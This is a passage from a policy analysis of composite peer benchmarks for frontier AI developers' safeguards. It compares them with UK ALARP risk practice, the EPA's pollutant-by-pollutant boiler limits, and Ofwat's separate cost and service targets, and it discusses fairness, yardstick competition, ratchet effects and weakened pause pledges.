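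Comparing every measure with the same baseline can give the wrong answer, because two measures may remove some of the same risk. The industry association Oil & Gas UK acknowledges in its *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) that an expensive measure may be reasonably practicable on its own but not once the company has taken a cheaper one.

Suppose a developer's models cause expected harm of $1 billion a year, and the disproportion factor is 10. The regulator is considering three measures:

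- Tighter controls on staff access to the weights would cost $50 million a year and remove 40% of the risk.
- A better misuse classifier would also cost $50 million a year and would remove 25% of whatever risk remained.
- A separate, isolated data centre would cost $300 million a year and remove 5% of whatever risk remained.

The two cheaper measures would cut the expected harm first to $600 million and then to $450 million. Both would easily pass the test in either order. Whether the data centre passes depends on how the regulator judges it.

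| Invented figures, per year | Cost | Harm prevented | Most the regulator could require | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre alone | $300 million | $50 million | $500 million | Required |
| All three as a package | $400 million | $572.5 million | $5.7 billion | Required |
| Data centre after the other two | $300 million | $22.5 million | $225 million | Not required |

Judging the data centre alone credits it with preventing some harm that the cheaper measures would prevent anyway. Judging the whole package obscures the data centre's poor value because the other two measures are good value. Only the last row compares the extra $300 million with the extra harm it would prevent. The real limit in that row might be even lower than $225 million, because HSE allows a smaller disproportion when the remaining risk is smaller.

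A company that had already built the data centre might have to keep it. Oil & Gas UK warns against "reverse ALARP", in which a firm argues that a safety measure it once had is no longer worth repairing or replacing. In the association's view, the firm's earlier decision to install the measure shows that reinstating it is good practice. HSE is more lenient about voluntary measures and lets an employer drop from its own higher standard to one that HSE accepts. Two developers with the same risks could therefore have different duties if a regulator took the stricter view.

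Weakest links create the opposite problem, because measures may look worthless one at a time. Suppose an attacker tries either theft or misuse each year, each with a 10% chance of success, and a successful attack causes $10 billion of harm. Expected harm is $1 billion a year. Cutting theft's chance of success to 1% prevents none of it, because the attacker switches to misuse. Improving only the classifier that blocks misuse fails for the same reason. Doing both cuts expected harm to $100 million. If each measure costs $200 million a year, a regulator that considered them separately would require neither, although together they would prevent $900 million of harm for $400 million.

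### The composite as a list of candidates

These examples suggest using the composite as a list of measures to test. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document on major accident hazards such as chemical plants, asked operators two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" A composite gives a good first answer to the first question, because some developer has already adopted each measure on it. To answer the second, a developer has to justify every measure it leaves out.

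The regulator would start with the full list, except for combinations the developer had shown to be impossible. It would then estimate how much harm each measure prevented when all the others were in place. If any measures failed the test, the regulator would remove the one with the highest ratio of cost to harm prevented and recalculate the rest, repeating this until every remaining measure passed. Measures the regulator had already recognised as relevant good practice would stay on the list throughout.

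In the three-measure example, the data centre is removed and the other two measures stay. In the weakest-link example, both measures stay, because each is worth $900 million as long as the other is there. Removing measures one at a time also matters when two do the same job. Each looks useless while the other is in place, so a regulator that removed every failing measure at once would lose both.

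The resulting standard could be stricter than the best developer's practice in one area and more lenient in another. A lagging developer might have to copy Developer A's controls on staff access because they are cheap, but not Developer B's expensive monitoring system if a simpler one stopped nearly as much misuse. It couldn't skip a worthwhile measure just because it had done well elsewhere, as it could if it only had to match the best developer's overall safety.

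The list also needs measures that no developer has adopted. SaferAI's peer ceiling for letting outside evaluators report without interference is zero, so a list drawn only from existing safety frameworks would omit this measure. HSE's first question has no such limit because it is about what the operator could do, regardless of competitors.

The hardest part would be estimating the harm. In the example, the data centre fails the test because the two cheaper measures leave $450 million of expected harm, but it would pass if they left $600 million. Nobody can estimate AI risks that precisely. Under the UKOPA checklist, a narrow failure is weak evidence when the inputs are uncertain by a factor of three or more, unless the firm has already used the most cautious figures. HSE also expected firms to adopt measures that looked reasonable at first sight when the uncertainty was large or the worst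 case was severe enough.

Under that approach, the developer couldn't avoid building the data centre by citing its best estimate of $450 million. If the true figure could be three times its estimate, the developer could be confident that the measure failed only if the estimate were below $200 million.

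## How US pollution law and English water regulation settled the same choice

Two older regulators have had to decide whether a company should match the best performance in each area or the best company overall. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this choice when it limited toxic air pollution, and Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, faced it when it set prices and service targets. Both chose a separate benchmark for each area, and companies in both countries objected that hardly any company had met all the benchmarks at once. A US appeals court upheld the EPA's approach in 2016. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which hears appeals against Ofwat's price decisions, eased some of the demands in 2021 and 2026 but kept the separate benchmarks.

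### Limits taken from the cleanest plants

From 1970 to 1990, the EPA had to set its limits according to how dangerous each pollutant was. Scientists were often unsure of the danger, and the agency listed only eight pollutants as hazardous in that time and set limits for seven. *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2016), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., recounts that Congress then listed nearly two hundred pollutants itself and told the EPA to base its limits on what the cleanest plants had already achieved.

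The EPA now sets each limit in two steps. It first sets a floor, and it can't consider cost in doing so. For a new plant, the floor must at least match the performance of the best similar plant. The floor for existing plants is less strict and reflects a group of top performers. The EPA then looks at whether plants could do better than the floor, and it weighs cost, energy use and other environmental effects only in this second step.

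Congress wanted a minimum that arguments about cost couldn't weaken. In its notice setting new limits for industrial boilers, EPA (2011) quotes a member of Congress who feared that economic objections would "gut the standards". In Britain, by contrast, HSE considers cost before it recognises a practice as good.

The boiler rules cover more than 200,000 boilers in places such as factories, hotels and hospitals, and a parallel rule covers incinerators at commercial and industrial sites. The EPA often couldn't find one unit that was best for every pollutant, because a boiler might be among the cleanest for one and among the dirtiest for another. It therefore based the limit for each pollutant on the units that performed best on that pollutant, which it called the "pollutant-by-pollutant" approach. This produced a composite standard, and for some kinds of unit, few or none had met all the limits.

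| Kind of unit | Existing units that had met every limit |
|---|---|
| Boilers burning heavy oil, limits for new units | None |
| Coal boilers with stokers, limits for existing units | None |
| Small, remote incinerators, limits for existing units | 2 of 28 |
| Small, remote incinerators, limits for new units | None |

The EPA said that a number of boilers already met every limit for existing boilers. This is consistent with the table, because the rules also cover many kinds of boiler that the table does not.

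The composite could also have been much stricter. The EPA compared boilers only with others that burned the same main fuel and, in some cases, fed it the same way. For most kinds of high-emission boiler, it limited just four pollutants, including mercury and carbon monoxide, and used some of them as stand-ins for others on the list. Having fewer competitors or fewer areas lowers a composite, as it does in SaferAI's scores. Most plants measure their emissions in three short test runs, so the EPA also added a statistical margin to the best results to allow for normal variation.

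### The objection to a "hypothetical composite"

Industry groups argued that the law required the EPA to find the best unit overall and take every limit from it. The court illustrated their position with three incinerators. If Incinerator 3 was the best overall, its emissions would set every limit, even if Incinerator 1 emitted less carbon monoxide and Incinerator 2 emitted fewer particles. The equivalent approach for AI developers is a profile match.

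The law refers to what the best "source" or "unit" has achieved in practice, and the companies' main argument was that this couldn't mean a "hypothetical composite" of several units. Some suggested that the EPA could find the best real unit by weighting each pollutant by its toxicity, adding up each unit's weighted emissions and ranking the units by their totals.

The EPA replied that the worst unit for one pollutant could then count as the best overall. If the boilers that were best at controlling metals were also the worst at controlling organic chemicals, the limit for either metals or organic chemicals would reflect poor performance. Choosing between them would require the EPA to judge which pollutant mattered more, and it thought Congress had ruled out such judgments when it told the agency to stop setting limits based on risk.

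Industry replied that if a whole-plant approach produced a lax floor for some pollutant, the EPA could still tighten that limit in the second step. But the EPA would then have to justify the tighter limit on cost, whereas the floor was meant to apply regardless of cost. The agency also cited an earlier appeals court ruling, *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA*, which had upheld limits taken from different plants even though no single plant had met them all.

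### Why the court sided with the EPA

The D.C. Circuit found that the law required the EPA to use the best units but didn't specify how to decide which were best. The law could be read to mean the best units overall or the best for each pollutant. The court preferred the EPA's reading, the best for each pollutant, because the floor exists to measure how far plants can reduce emissions, and the law requires reductions in each listed pollutant.

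The judges also asked how the EPA would identify the best unit overall, and found problems with both methods they could think of. The first was to add up each unit's emissions and choose the unit with the lowest total. That unit might emit very little of some pollutants and a lot of others, so some limits would be strict and others lenient "with no principled reason for the difference".

According to the EPA, hydrogen chloride makes up 69% of the hazardous pollution from these boilers and hydrogen fluoride another 21%, while metals, including mercury, lead and arsenic, together make up about 6%. Adding up tonnes would therefore rank boilers almost entirely on the two acid gases, and a boiler with the worst mercury emissions in the country could easily come first.

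The other method was to favour units that emitted the least of the most dangerous pollutants. The EPA would have had to rank the pollutants by risk, and Congress had given it no guidance on how to do so. Ranking them would also have brought back the kind of assessment that Congress had abandoned in 1990.

Industry's best evidence of what Congress intended was a 1990 speech by Senator Durenberger about pollution controls that can't operate together. Suppose one device captures particles better, another reduces carbon monoxide better, and a plant can't use both. Durenberger said the EPA should then choose the technology that "best benefits human health and the environment on the whole". The companies took this to mean that the EPA should always judge plants as a whole.

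The court read the speech as applying only to incompatible controls, and the companies hadn't identified any. The EPA had found no technical reason why plants couldn't combine the devices. The limits weren't unlawful just because few or no units had met all of them.

Durenberger's rule is a sensible exception to a composite because it drops the combination only where two measures actually conflict. A regulator still has to decide which of the two does more good overall. The court didn't want the EPA to make that kind of judgment for every pollutant, but it is easier to defend for one pair of devices than for a whole industry. AI developers that claim a conflict would face a similar demand under the three-step test described earlier.

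The court was less convincing on the small, remote incinerators. These burn waste in batches, and industry said the "best" ones had been burning cleaner waste on the day of the test. If so, taking the best result for each pollutant would combine results from several incinerators on days when their waste was unusually clean, much as a composite of AI scores combines marks that several scorers set too high. The judges replied that the companies had offered no evidence that any limit was out of reach, and that a limit isn't unreasonable just because it is hard to meet. That was enough to decide the case, but it doesn't answer the statistical objection, because the two incinerators that met every limit may have had either better controls or cleaner waste.

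### The end of judicial deference

The 2016 ruling relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. If a law was ambiguous, judges had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether the pollutant-by-pollutant approach was the best reading of the Clean Air Act.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means. The effect was clear that September in the D.C. Circuit's *United States Sugar Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), which involved the same company and the same part of the Act. U.S. Sugar had spent $65 million on a boiler in Florida that burns sugarcane waste. The boiler met the strictest limits in force when the company finished it in 2019. The EPA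 wanted to apply limits for "new" boilers that it first proposed in 2020, and meeting them would have cost tens of millions of dollars more.

The judges thought the definition of a "new" source, on its own, could be read either way. Under *Chevron*, that ambiguity might have been enough for the EPA to win. Instead, the judges considered the definition alongside the rest of the Act and decided that U.S. Sugar had the better reading.

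The 2016 ruling remains a precedent. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court said it was not calling earlier decisions into question merely because they had relied on *Chevron*. The D.C. Circuit also described the boiler limits that had survived the first case as "still-valid". But nobody in the 2024 case challenged the pollutant-by-pollutant approach, so the court was not reaffirming it.

The precedent would be less useful to a federal agency that wanted to impose a composite under a different law. The agency could borrow the court's reasons, some of which don't depend on deference, such as that adding up unlike pollutants gives arbitrary results. But it would have to persuade judges that "best" in its own law meant the best in each area, when the 2016 court had accepted that similar words could mean either that or the best overall. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating which it meant.

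### Ofwat's separate benchmarks for cost and service

Most households in England and Wales can't choose their water company, so Ofwat compares the companies with each other. Every five years it decides how much each may charge and what service each must provide. The review it finished in 2019 covered 2020 to 2025.

Ofwat uses statistical models to estimate what each company should spend on its normal work, given conditions such as how complex its water treatment is. It then ranks the companies by how their actual spending compares with the estimate. It set the benchmark at the fourth most efficient of 17 companies for water and the third of ten for sewerage. Ofwat also expected every company to become 1.1% more productive each year.

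Ofwat set the service targets separately. For water supply interruptions, sewage flooding inside buildings, and pollution incidents, every company had to reach roughly the level Ofwat expected of the best quarter of the industry. Companies return money to customers if they miss a target and can earn more if they beat it. Each company had about 40 service commitments, but most didn't work this way.

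Thirteen companies accepted the result, but Anglian, Bristol, Northumbrian and Yorkshire rejected it, and their cases went to the CMA. Yorkshire complained that Ofwat had worked out its cost and service demands separately. According to Ofwat's *Reference of the PR19 final determinations* (2020), the company said it would have to take money from long-term maintenance to avoid penalties for poor service. It also argued that the company that set the cost benchmark for sewerage had not reached the service targets, so Yorkshire couldn't be expected to reach them with the same money. Anglian objected that each further improvement in service costs more than the last.

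### Whether any water company had met the benchmarks together

Ofwat's figures in another volume of the same reply show that one company, Portsmouth Water, had clearly met the cost and service benchmarks together. It was the most efficient company for water, and its customers lost an average of 3.9 minutes of supply in 2018–19, against a target of 5 minutes for 2024–25. But Portsmouth was a special case because it has no sewers, so the other two service targets didn't apply to it. It also ranked only 11th of 17 for leakage, where Ofwat wanted each company to improve but set no common level.

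Ofwat named South Staffs Water as a second example, but its own figures are less favourable. South Staffs had 7.15 minutes of interruptions in 2018–19, and Ofwat noted under its rankings that the company had not met the new target, based on the trial data companies had reported.

Sewerage was worse. The table shows the latest service results Ofwat had at the time for the three companies that met the cost benchmark. Flooding is per 10,000 sewer connections and pollution is per 10,000 kilometres of sewer.

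| Company | Cost rank, 2014–19 | Flooding incidents, 2018–19 | Pollution incidents, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severn Trent | 1 | 1.75 | 31 |
| Wessex | 2 | 1.43 | 24 |
| Northumbrian | 3 | 2.91 | 12 |
| Target for 2024–25 | | 1.34 | 19.5 |

None of the three had met both service targets. Ofwat credited Wessex with meeting the flooding target, which it did in three of the five years shown but not in the latest. Northumbrian had easily met the pollution target but had more than twice the permitted flooding. By Ofwat's assessment, none of the other nine sewerage companies had met the pollution target, so no company had met both, regardless of spending.

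The figures show that, for sewerage, Ofwat was asking for a combination no company had yet achieved. They don't prove that the combination was impossible, because the targets were for several years later and the companies still had time to improve.

Yorkshire's argument would lead to a profile match, in which the company that sets the cost benchmark also sets the service targets. If that company were Northumbrian, every company would have had to cut pollution incidents to 12, well below Ofwat's target, but could have had 2.91 flooding incidents instead of 1.34. If it were Severn Trent, the most efficient company, the limits would have been 31 pollution incidents and 1.75 flooding incidents. The D.C. Circuit's complaint about boilers applies equally here, because customers would get strict protection from one kind of sewage problem and weak protection from the other for no good reason.

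### Separate and total cost benchmarks

A similar problem arises when a regulator benchmarks each category of cost separately, which utility economists often call cherry-picking. Suppose one water company keeps its old pipes and spends £60 million a year on repairs and £40 million on new equipment. Another replaces its pipes early and spends £40 million on repairs and £60 million on new equipment. Both spend £100 million. A regulator that took the lower figure in each category would allow only £80 million, even though a company can't combine the low repair bill of new pipes with the low investment that comes from keeping old ones.

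The usual remedy is to compare total costs. Ofwat moved in this direction in 2014 by adopting a "totex" (total expenditure) framework, partly to give companies more freedom in how they met their targets. A company can then choose between repair and replacement without being held to a benchmark based on the cheapest version of each.

Total cost benchmarks don't remove the problem if the regulator still compares each service separately. Ofwat ranked water and sewerage costs in separate lists, and none of the ten companies that provide both services met both cost benchmarks. Severn Trent ranked first for sewerage but 14th for water, while Yorkshire ranked second for water but seventh for sewerage. South West came closest, at fourth and fifth. Some companies may be better at one service than the other, but the way a company divides shared costs, such as offices and computer systems, can also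 make one service look cheap and the other expensive.

The same difficulty arises between cost and quality, because a company can look efficient by providing poor service. In *Benchmarking and incentive regulation of quality of service* (2005), Giannakis, Jamasb and Pollitt found that British electricity distribution companies with low costs didn't necessarily provide good service. They recommended benchmarking cost and quality together.

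Ofwat tried adding measures of service quality to its cost models, but they generally weren't statistically significant and their effect on cost was unclear. This is weak evidence that better service costs nothing to provide, because 17 companies are too few to detect anything but a large effect.

### Ofwat's reply to the companies

Ofwat accepted that it had first set the demands on cost and service separately, but said it had then reviewed them together. Before its final decision, it lowered the expected productivity gain from 1.5% to 1.1% a year, relaxed the target for supply interruptions and gave companies that already had low leakage £111 million to reduce it further.

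Ofwat also denied that low costs and good service were in conflict. When it compared the companies' cost and service rankings, it found that efficient companies tended, if anything, to provide slightly better service. Anglian objected that the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. For sewerage, the relationship nearly disappeared when Ofwat accounted for the size of the gaps between companies as well as their order.

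Even a strong relationship between cost and service across companies wouldn't have shown whether improving service raises costs. A well-run company may have lower costs and better service than a badly run one, yet both might have to spend more to improve their service further. Anglian made essentially this point when it asked Ofwat to look at how each company's costs changed as its service changed. Ofwat thought five years of data was too little for a reliable answer.

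In June 2020, Ofwat gave a better argument. It agreed that improvements can become more expensive at higher levels of service. But it argued that if efficient companies were already at or near the targets, their past spending included the cost of that service, and so did the allowances Ofwat had derived from it. This argument works well for Portsmouth but less well for sewerage, because Northumbrian had paid for low pollution without low flooding, and Wessex had paid for nearly the opposite.

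Ofwat's most important reply was that it was "not expecting a company to be good at everything", so it didn't expect any company to be in the top quarter on every measure. It expected an efficient company's rewards and penalties to cancel out on average. Northumbrian could use its rewards for low pollution to pay its penalties for flooding.

This makes Ofwat's standard much more flexible than the EPA's. A boiler that exceeds its mercury limit can't make up for it by emitting less carbon monoxide, but a water company can offset a missed target by beating another, at prices set by Ofwat. In the terms used for AI, Ofwat takes its targets from a composite but enforces them rather like a total match. The total is still demanding, because a company breaks even only if it gains as much money from beating some targets as it loses from missing others.

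Offsetting is possible only because Ofwat sets its targets below the best performance. If each target were the best result any company had achieved, no company could beat one, and any shortfall would lead to a net penalty. A composite AI benchmark made of the highest score in each area would have the same problem.

### The appeals of 2021 and 2026

When a company appeals, the CMA reconsiders the whole price decision from scratch. By October 2020, it had provisionally adopted Ofwat's overall approach to costs and most of its statistical models, as Ofwat noted in its response. The link between cost and service was still in dispute.

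In March 2021, the CMA's *Summary of Final Determinations* (2021) set new price controls for all four companies. The Water Report's *Competition watchdog publishes its full PR19 redeterminations report* (2021) puts their extra spending allowance at £400 million and their permitted return at 3.2%, up from the 2.96% that Ofwat had set. It estimated that average bills would be £10 to £13 higher than under Ofwat's decision. The appeals therefore made the package easier for the companies to afford, but they didn't lead to a rule that cost and service targets had to come from the same company.

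The next dispute concerned 2025 to 2030, for which Ofwat had extended its approach by setting common service measures in 24 areas, compared with up to 15 before. The companies that appealed made 41 requests about service targets and the payments attached to them, mostly for easier targets, lower penalties or more protection from risk. The CMA accepted two in full and six in part, and said that it had "largely upheld" Ofwat's framework (*Water PR24 References Final Determinations Volume 3*, published on 10 March 2026).

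Some changes moved targets from strong performance towards the middle of the industry. The CMA used newer data to reset the starting level for supply interruptions to the industry median, which allowed companies more minutes of lost supply before they incurred penalties. It also moved Anglian's target for sewage flooding outside buildings closer to the median. It changed the common target for pollution incidents only to reflect newer data.

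The CMA examined the requests one at a time and assessed the combined risk separately. It concluded that the service incentives would reduce companies' expected return on equity by less than 0.2 percentage points. If that is right, an efficient company should come close to breaking even, as Ofwat had intended. The CMA declined to redesign the framework for the companies that had appealed, because the others would have stayed under the old one. By then the government had set out a plan for a new water regulator to make the incentives simpler and more predictable.

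### How far the comparison holds for AI

An AI regulator would find it harder than the EPA or Ofwat to identify the best performer in each area. An inspector can measure mercury from two chimneys in the same units, and an accountant can compare two companies' spending in pounds. There is not yet a common measure of how well two AI developers secure their model weights, and developers describe their protection on different scales.

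Common units wouldn't be enough for a whole-developer standard either. The EPA could have measured every pollutant in tonnes, but the D.C. Circuit objected to adding them up because the emitting unit with the lowest total might release unusually large amounts of some pollutants. Ofwat combines its service measures, but only after putting a price on each. For AI developers, someone would have to decide how many points of outside evaluation a point of model-weight security is worth, and the published AI rankings already change with that choice.

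A composite avoids this because it doesn't compare one area with another. That is the strongest argument an AI regulator could take from the boiler case. The court also argued that Congress had told the EPA not to set its minimum according to danger, but that is much less relevant here. Laws on frontier AI exist mainly to prevent catastrophes, so a regulator could hardly ignore which safeguards prevent the most harm.

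Congress also fixed the list of pollutants. The EPA could merge some by using stand-ins, but industry didn't have to worry that the agency would split a pollutant such as mercury into several to make the rules tougher. No such list exists for AI safeguards, so a legislature that wants a composite should probably name the areas itself.

The water cases are most useful for what they show about spending. Ofwat knew what each company spent, so the companies and the CMA could check whether a firm that did well in one area had saved money in another. AI regulators have no comparable figures. Suppose two developers each spend $100 million a year on safeguards. One puts $70 million into weight security and $30 million into misuse classifiers, and the other does the reverse. If each is the best in the area where it spends more, a laggard might need $140 million a year to match both, which is more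 than either leader has ever spent. Regulators could not learn this from the published scores.

The bill could also be much smaller for AI developers than for water companies. A developer may be able to copy a published method for training a classifier at a fraction of what it cost to invent, while a water company has to dig up its own streets whatever its neighbours have learned. A regulator could check this by collecting each developer's spending and results by safeguard area. With only about a dozen developers, statistical comparisons would be even weaker than Ofwat's, so the regulator would also need to ask engineers what a given improvement would cost.

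Ofwat's system of rewards and penalties would be a poor model for the most dangerous AI risks. If a water company has too many floods but very few pollution incidents, its customers can get some compensation and the regulator can reasonably call the result fair. But a developer that loses its model weights to a thief can't undo the damage with excellent classifiers. For safeguards against such risks, fixed minimums like the EPA's make more sense. Offsetting is easier to justify when a shortfall, such as a late report or a slightly shorter evaluation, does limited and reversible harm.

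## Fairness to laggards and incentives for leaders

When the boiler owners and water companies objected that hardly anyone had met every benchmark at once, they were partly complaining about fairness. A lagging AI developer could make the same complaint about a composite standard. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A company shouldn't have to do more than somebody has shown is possible.
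2. Nobody has shown that one developer can do everything in the composite.
3. It is therefore unfair to require the composite.

The second premise is true if a single company must have implemented every safeguard at once, but not if it is enough that some company has implemented each one. The difference matters only where two safeguards conflict, and the fair remedy then is to stop requiring that combination, as Senator Durenberger proposed for boilers. The premise therefore supports exceptions to a composite standard, but doesn't show that the whole standard is unfair.

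The first premise is too strong, because regulators sometimes require what nobody has done yet. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) describes environmental rules that set a standard before the clean technology exists, to make an industry develop it. California adopted such a rule for zero-emission vehicles in 1990, then relaxed the schedule several times because few vehicles that met the standard were commercially feasible. Setting an ambitious target isn't obviously unfair, but it would be unfair to fine a carmaker for missing a target that proved infeasible. A composite benchmark is therefore easiest to defend as a target with a deadline that the regulator can extend.

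### When the composite binds only laggards

A stronger objection is that a composite can require more of the worst developer than of the best. In the worked example, a composite that binds only D would raise D's score from 9 points to 27, past B's 20. The regulator intervenes because D protects the public less well than its competitors do, which justifies making D catch up with B but not overtake it.

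The regulator might answer that D has broken its promises or has a more dangerous model. Either could justify stricter treatment, but then the rule should apply to any developer with such a record or model, including B.

Applying a composite benchmark only to laggards also creates an abrupt cutoff. If it applies to developers with less than half of the best total, D must gain 18 more points if it scores 9, but none if it scores 10. At 9, D's easiest response is to gain only one point.

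Applying the composite to every developer solves both problems. D still has the most to do, but only because it has done the least so far, and every developer lags on at least one safeguard. The table shows some of the governance scores that Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and OpenAI for their written policies.

| Governance measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Best of twelve companies |
|---|---|---|---|
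| Executive in charge of risk | 75% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| Group that advises leaders on risk | 10% | 90% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| Board committee on risk | 25% | 90% | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 90% (G42) |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | 25% | 90% (Anthropic, G42) |

Anthropic would need a stronger advisory group and board committee, and OpenAI would need a risk executive and an internal audit, so neither could say that the regulator had singled it out.

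The same requirement can still be a heavier burden for a small company, which has less income to pay for it. A regulator could limit this problem with a revenue threshold, like the $500 million one in California's law.

A composite benchmark that binds every developer would probably be harder to enact than one that binds only laggards, because every developer would have a reason to oppose it. Leaders have a commercial reason to support the narrower version, since it burdens their competitors but not them.

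### How cheaply laggards can copy

A laggard may need less work to meet a composite benchmark than its score suggests, since copying a safeguard is often easier than inventing one. Written rules are the easiest to copy. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously, commits the company to protecting them from retaliation, and rules out non-disparagement agreements that could discourage former employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI could adopt similar wording quickly.

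Putting the rules into practice is harder than writing them. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

Copying is also difficult when the leader keeps its method secret, as companies usually do with weight security. A laggard might learn that the best developer scores 9 without learning how it earned that score. The regulator may know the method, but sharing it could help a thief and would reveal a competitor's trade secrets. The laggard would have to work out its own method, and might spend more than the leader did. It would be fair to give the laggard more time for this than for copying a published policy.

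A patent can make even a public method expensive. In 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator that refiners could make lower-emission petrol fairly cheaply. The regulator then adopted standards that overlapped with a patent Unocal had applied for but not mentioned. According to Puller, courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. An AI regulator could avoid this by asking developers about patents before it adds their methods to a composite.

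### Yardstick competition

A peer standard also affects what the leaders do next. Economists have studied this as yardstick competition, in which a regulator judges each company by the results of similar ones. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed it for monopolies, which have little reason to cut costs if the regulator lets them set prices that cover whatever they spend.

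Suppose three water companies spend £80, £90 and £100 per household, and the regulator lets each one charge the average cost of the other two. The first can charge £95 and makes £15, the second can charge £90 and breaks even, and the third can charge £85 and loses £15. If the third company cuts its cost to £90, it can still charge £85, so it keeps the full £10 saving. The cut also lowers what each of the other two can charge by £5, which puts pressure on them to save too.

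This works because a company's own results don't affect its own target. A composite has the same effect on D, since D can improve a lot without making its own target harder. It gives the leaders less encouragement because an AI developer that exceeds a safety requirement earns nothing from the regulator, whereas a water company that beats its yardstick makes more money.

Companies might respond by agreeing to improve slowly. Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000) write in *Yardstick competition*, a study for a Dutch government research agency, that Shleifer recognised this danger. They add that companies don't need an explicit agreement, because each can hold back and see whether the others do the same. A composite would be harder to hold down this way than a whole-developer standard, because any company can raise it by improving in one area where it leads. To raise the whole-developer standard,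 a company has to improve on the best total.

Yardstick competition can also change what companies invest in. In a model by Canoy et al., companies shift spending from improvements that others can copy to improvements that help only themselves. An AI developer might similarly prefer a safeguard built around its own hardware to a classifier method that it could publish for others to use.

### The ratchet effect

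The ratchet effect occurs when good results now lead to harder targets later, so people hold back. Bhaskar (2014) notes that it was prominent in discussions of Soviet planning. Suppose a factory manager gets a bonus for meeting a target of 100 tonnes and could make 120. If the factory makes 120, the planners will raise next year's target to 120 and the manager will have to work much harder for the same bonus, so making 101 is safer.

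Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this way of setting targets "almost universal" in economic planning. But it doesn't always make people hold back. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good results, yet rejected the ratchet hypothesis because people who had done well tended to find their next target easier.

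Basing targets on other people's results can weaken the ratchet effect. *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect* found evidence of this in 354 units of a government agency that helps long-term unemployed people back into work. Meyer and Vickers (1997) are more cautious, showing in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives* that such comparisons can either strengthen or weaken incentives over time.

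Under a composite, the ratchet would mainly affect leaders. If A improves its weight security from 7 to 9, it has to stay at 9, even if it later decides the last two points weren't worth it. A might therefore delay the improvement or make it without telling anyone.

Anthropic has described a similar incentive in its former policy. GovAI reports that reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. California's law may also discourage ambitious promises, because a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A cautious company might follow a good practice without writing it down, and a composite based on written policies would not count it.

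### Raising rivals' costs

Some companies want stricter rules because the rules would hurt their competitors more. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency standards. DuPont, a leader in alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule. Some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation and hurt competitors that had no good alternative. American carmakers seem to have done the opposite in the 1970s, when analysts accused them of delaying emissions technology to hold back the standards.

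Puller built a model of both motives. The regulator announces a standard, companies decide how much to invest in meeting it cheaply, and the regulator then revises the standard based on their progress. A monopoly in this model invests nothing, because any advance would only bring a stricter rule. The regulation achieves 83% of its possible benefit, compared with 98% if the regulator commits to the standard in advance.

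With two competing companies, the figures are 99% and 100%. Neither company can keep the standard low by holding back, because the other could innovate and leave it with a stricter rule and higher costs. Puller warns that the results depend on the specific assumptions, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in AI.

Easy copying makes a composite fairer to laggards, but it also undermines this motive for leaders to improve. In the model, neither company invests anything when each can copy at least 80% of the other's advance. Regulation still achieves about nine-tenths of its possible benefit, because the companies can meet a fairly strict standard with the technology they already have.

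AI developers haven't yet faced a standard of this kind, so its effects on them can only be inferred. In the worked example, A could raise the composite from 27 to 28 by improving its weight security score from 9 to 10. If this cost A $20 million and each of its three competitors $50 million, A might do it for the competitive advantage alone. A developer with its own data centres would have reason to improve their physical security, because competitors that rent space would struggle to match it. Another safeguard might prevent more harm but give the developer no advantage because everyone could copy it easily.

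A cost test for each new measure would stop the most wasteful choices from binding everyone else, but it wouldn't remove the leader's bias in choosing what to work on.

### What the best developer can neglect

The whole-developer standard gives A much less power over its competitors. If A gains a point in weight security, its total rises to 19, still below B's 20, so the standard doesn't move. But the standard also gives B no reason to improve in its weak areas. B can stay at 5 in evaluation access indefinitely, even though C has reached 9.

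Only the runner-up, C, puts pressure on B. C has 19 points, so B can lose one point without falling behind. If B lost five, C would become the best developer and B would have to get back to 19. Anthropic and OpenAI are also one point apart in SaferAI's scores, which keeps the leader under some pressure. If the runner-up were far behind, the leader could let its safeguards weaken considerably before the standard required it to act.

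Under a profile match, laggards could neglect the same areas as the developer whose profile they had to match. If that developer were Anthropic, Meta would need to score only 25% on its board's oversight of risk.

The total match gives companies more freedom to decide how to improve, much as total cost benchmarks do for water companies. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Benchmarking or Yardstick Regulation* generally advises regulators to choose broad measures for this reason, but that advice suits costs better than safeguards that can't replace one another.

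### The weakened pause pledges

Peer standards can also fall. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make their response depend on what competitors do. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise in February and now promises only to consider a pause under conditions that include its competitors' actions. The reviewers warned that this approach encourages "a collective race to the bottom".

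Axios points out that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Their predictions therefore deserve some caution, but Anthropic itself acknowledges changing its pledge and has explained why. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports its argument that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and more responsible ones could no longer carry out safety research.

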